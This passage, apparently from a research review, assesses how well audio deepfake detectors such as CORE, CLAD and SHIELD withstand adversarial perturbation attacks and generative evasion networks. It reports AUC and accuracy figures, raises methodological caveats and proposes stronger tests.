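The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real recording scores as more real than a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ordinary manipulations are pitch shifting, filtering, noise and coarser sample values. FGSM computes its perturbation in one step, while the other three attacks refine theirs over many steps.

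| Detectors | No attack | Ordinary manipulations | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, average | 0.75 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Spectrogram, average | 0.86 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CORE | 0.88 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Under PGD, the waveform detectors ranked the fake above the real recording in about 91% of pairs. Compared with the average spectrogram detector, CORE did slightly worse under FGSM, the same under C&W, and slightly better under PGD and DeepFool. This is weak evidence that invariance fails to carry over to optimised attacks, because CORE also did badly against ordinary manipulations and so may not have learned much invariance.

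The exact figures deserve some caution. On one of the five datasets, every spectrogram detector has identical results for all four attacks, which is implausible. The attack settings also allowed changes of up to a fifth of full scale, which would be clearly audible, but the sound quality check used much milder settings.

Uddin and colleagues then retrained four detectors on attacked recordings. CORE's AUC under attack rose to 0.82, and the average for the two waveform detectors rose to 0.76. Uddin and colleagues do not report whether they computed new perturbations against the retrained detectors. If they reused the old ones, an attacker with access to the retrained detectors would probably lower these AUCs.

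None of the studies cited here reports how CLAD, or any other speech detector trained contrastively on ordinary manipulated pairs, performs under optimised attack. Wu and colleagues tested CLAD only against manipulations, as Uddin and colleagues point out. The image results give little reason to expect CLAD to withstand such an attack, but its length loss and narrower task make the comparison uncertain. A useful test would be to attack both CLAD and an AASIST model trained with plain augmentation, computing the perturbations separately for each complete detector, and report the FAR at several values of ε.

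### SHIELD

An attacker can also train a network to alter fake audio so that detectors accept it as real. Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, trained three such networks using feedback from existing detectors. Average accuracy across seven detectors on the In-the-Wild collection fell from 99.4% to between 34.7% and 45.0%. The effect varied, and on ASVspoof 2019 one attack reduced the accuracy of RawNet3, a successor to RawNet2, to 0.3%, while another left it at 99.2%.

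The SHIELD defence passes every recording through its own rewriting network and examines the original and rewritten versions together. Real speech should change noticeably because it gains traces of a generator. Fake speech altered to fool the detector already contains similar traces, so its two versions should be more alike.

An encoder then learns from triplets of these combined inputs: an anchor, a positive of the same class and a negative of the other class, where the classes are real speech and attacked fakes. The loss is

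max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + m)

where D is the squared distance and m is a margin, here set to 0. Distances of 0.50 to the positive and 0.51 to the negative already give a loss of zero, so the loss demands the right order but no clear separation. A small classifier makes the final decision.

This is almost the opposite of CLAD's approach, because SHIELD learns to recognise that an attack has taken place instead of ignoring it.

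SHIELD's average accuracy was between 98.1% and 99.6% on the three datasets when attacker and defender used the same kind of rewriting network, and between 98.6% and 98.9% when they used different kinds. Three earlier defences reached between 53% and 85%. The tests compared only real speech with attacked fakes, so they don't show whether SHIELD catches unattacked fakes.

SHIELD could also mistake genuine recordings for attacks. One of the three rewriting networks, SEGAN, was designed to enhance speech, so a real call that has gone through similar software may already contain the traces SHIELD uses to detect attacks. The researchers did not train an attack against SHIELD itself, so its accuracy against an attacker who knows about the second rewriting step is unknown.
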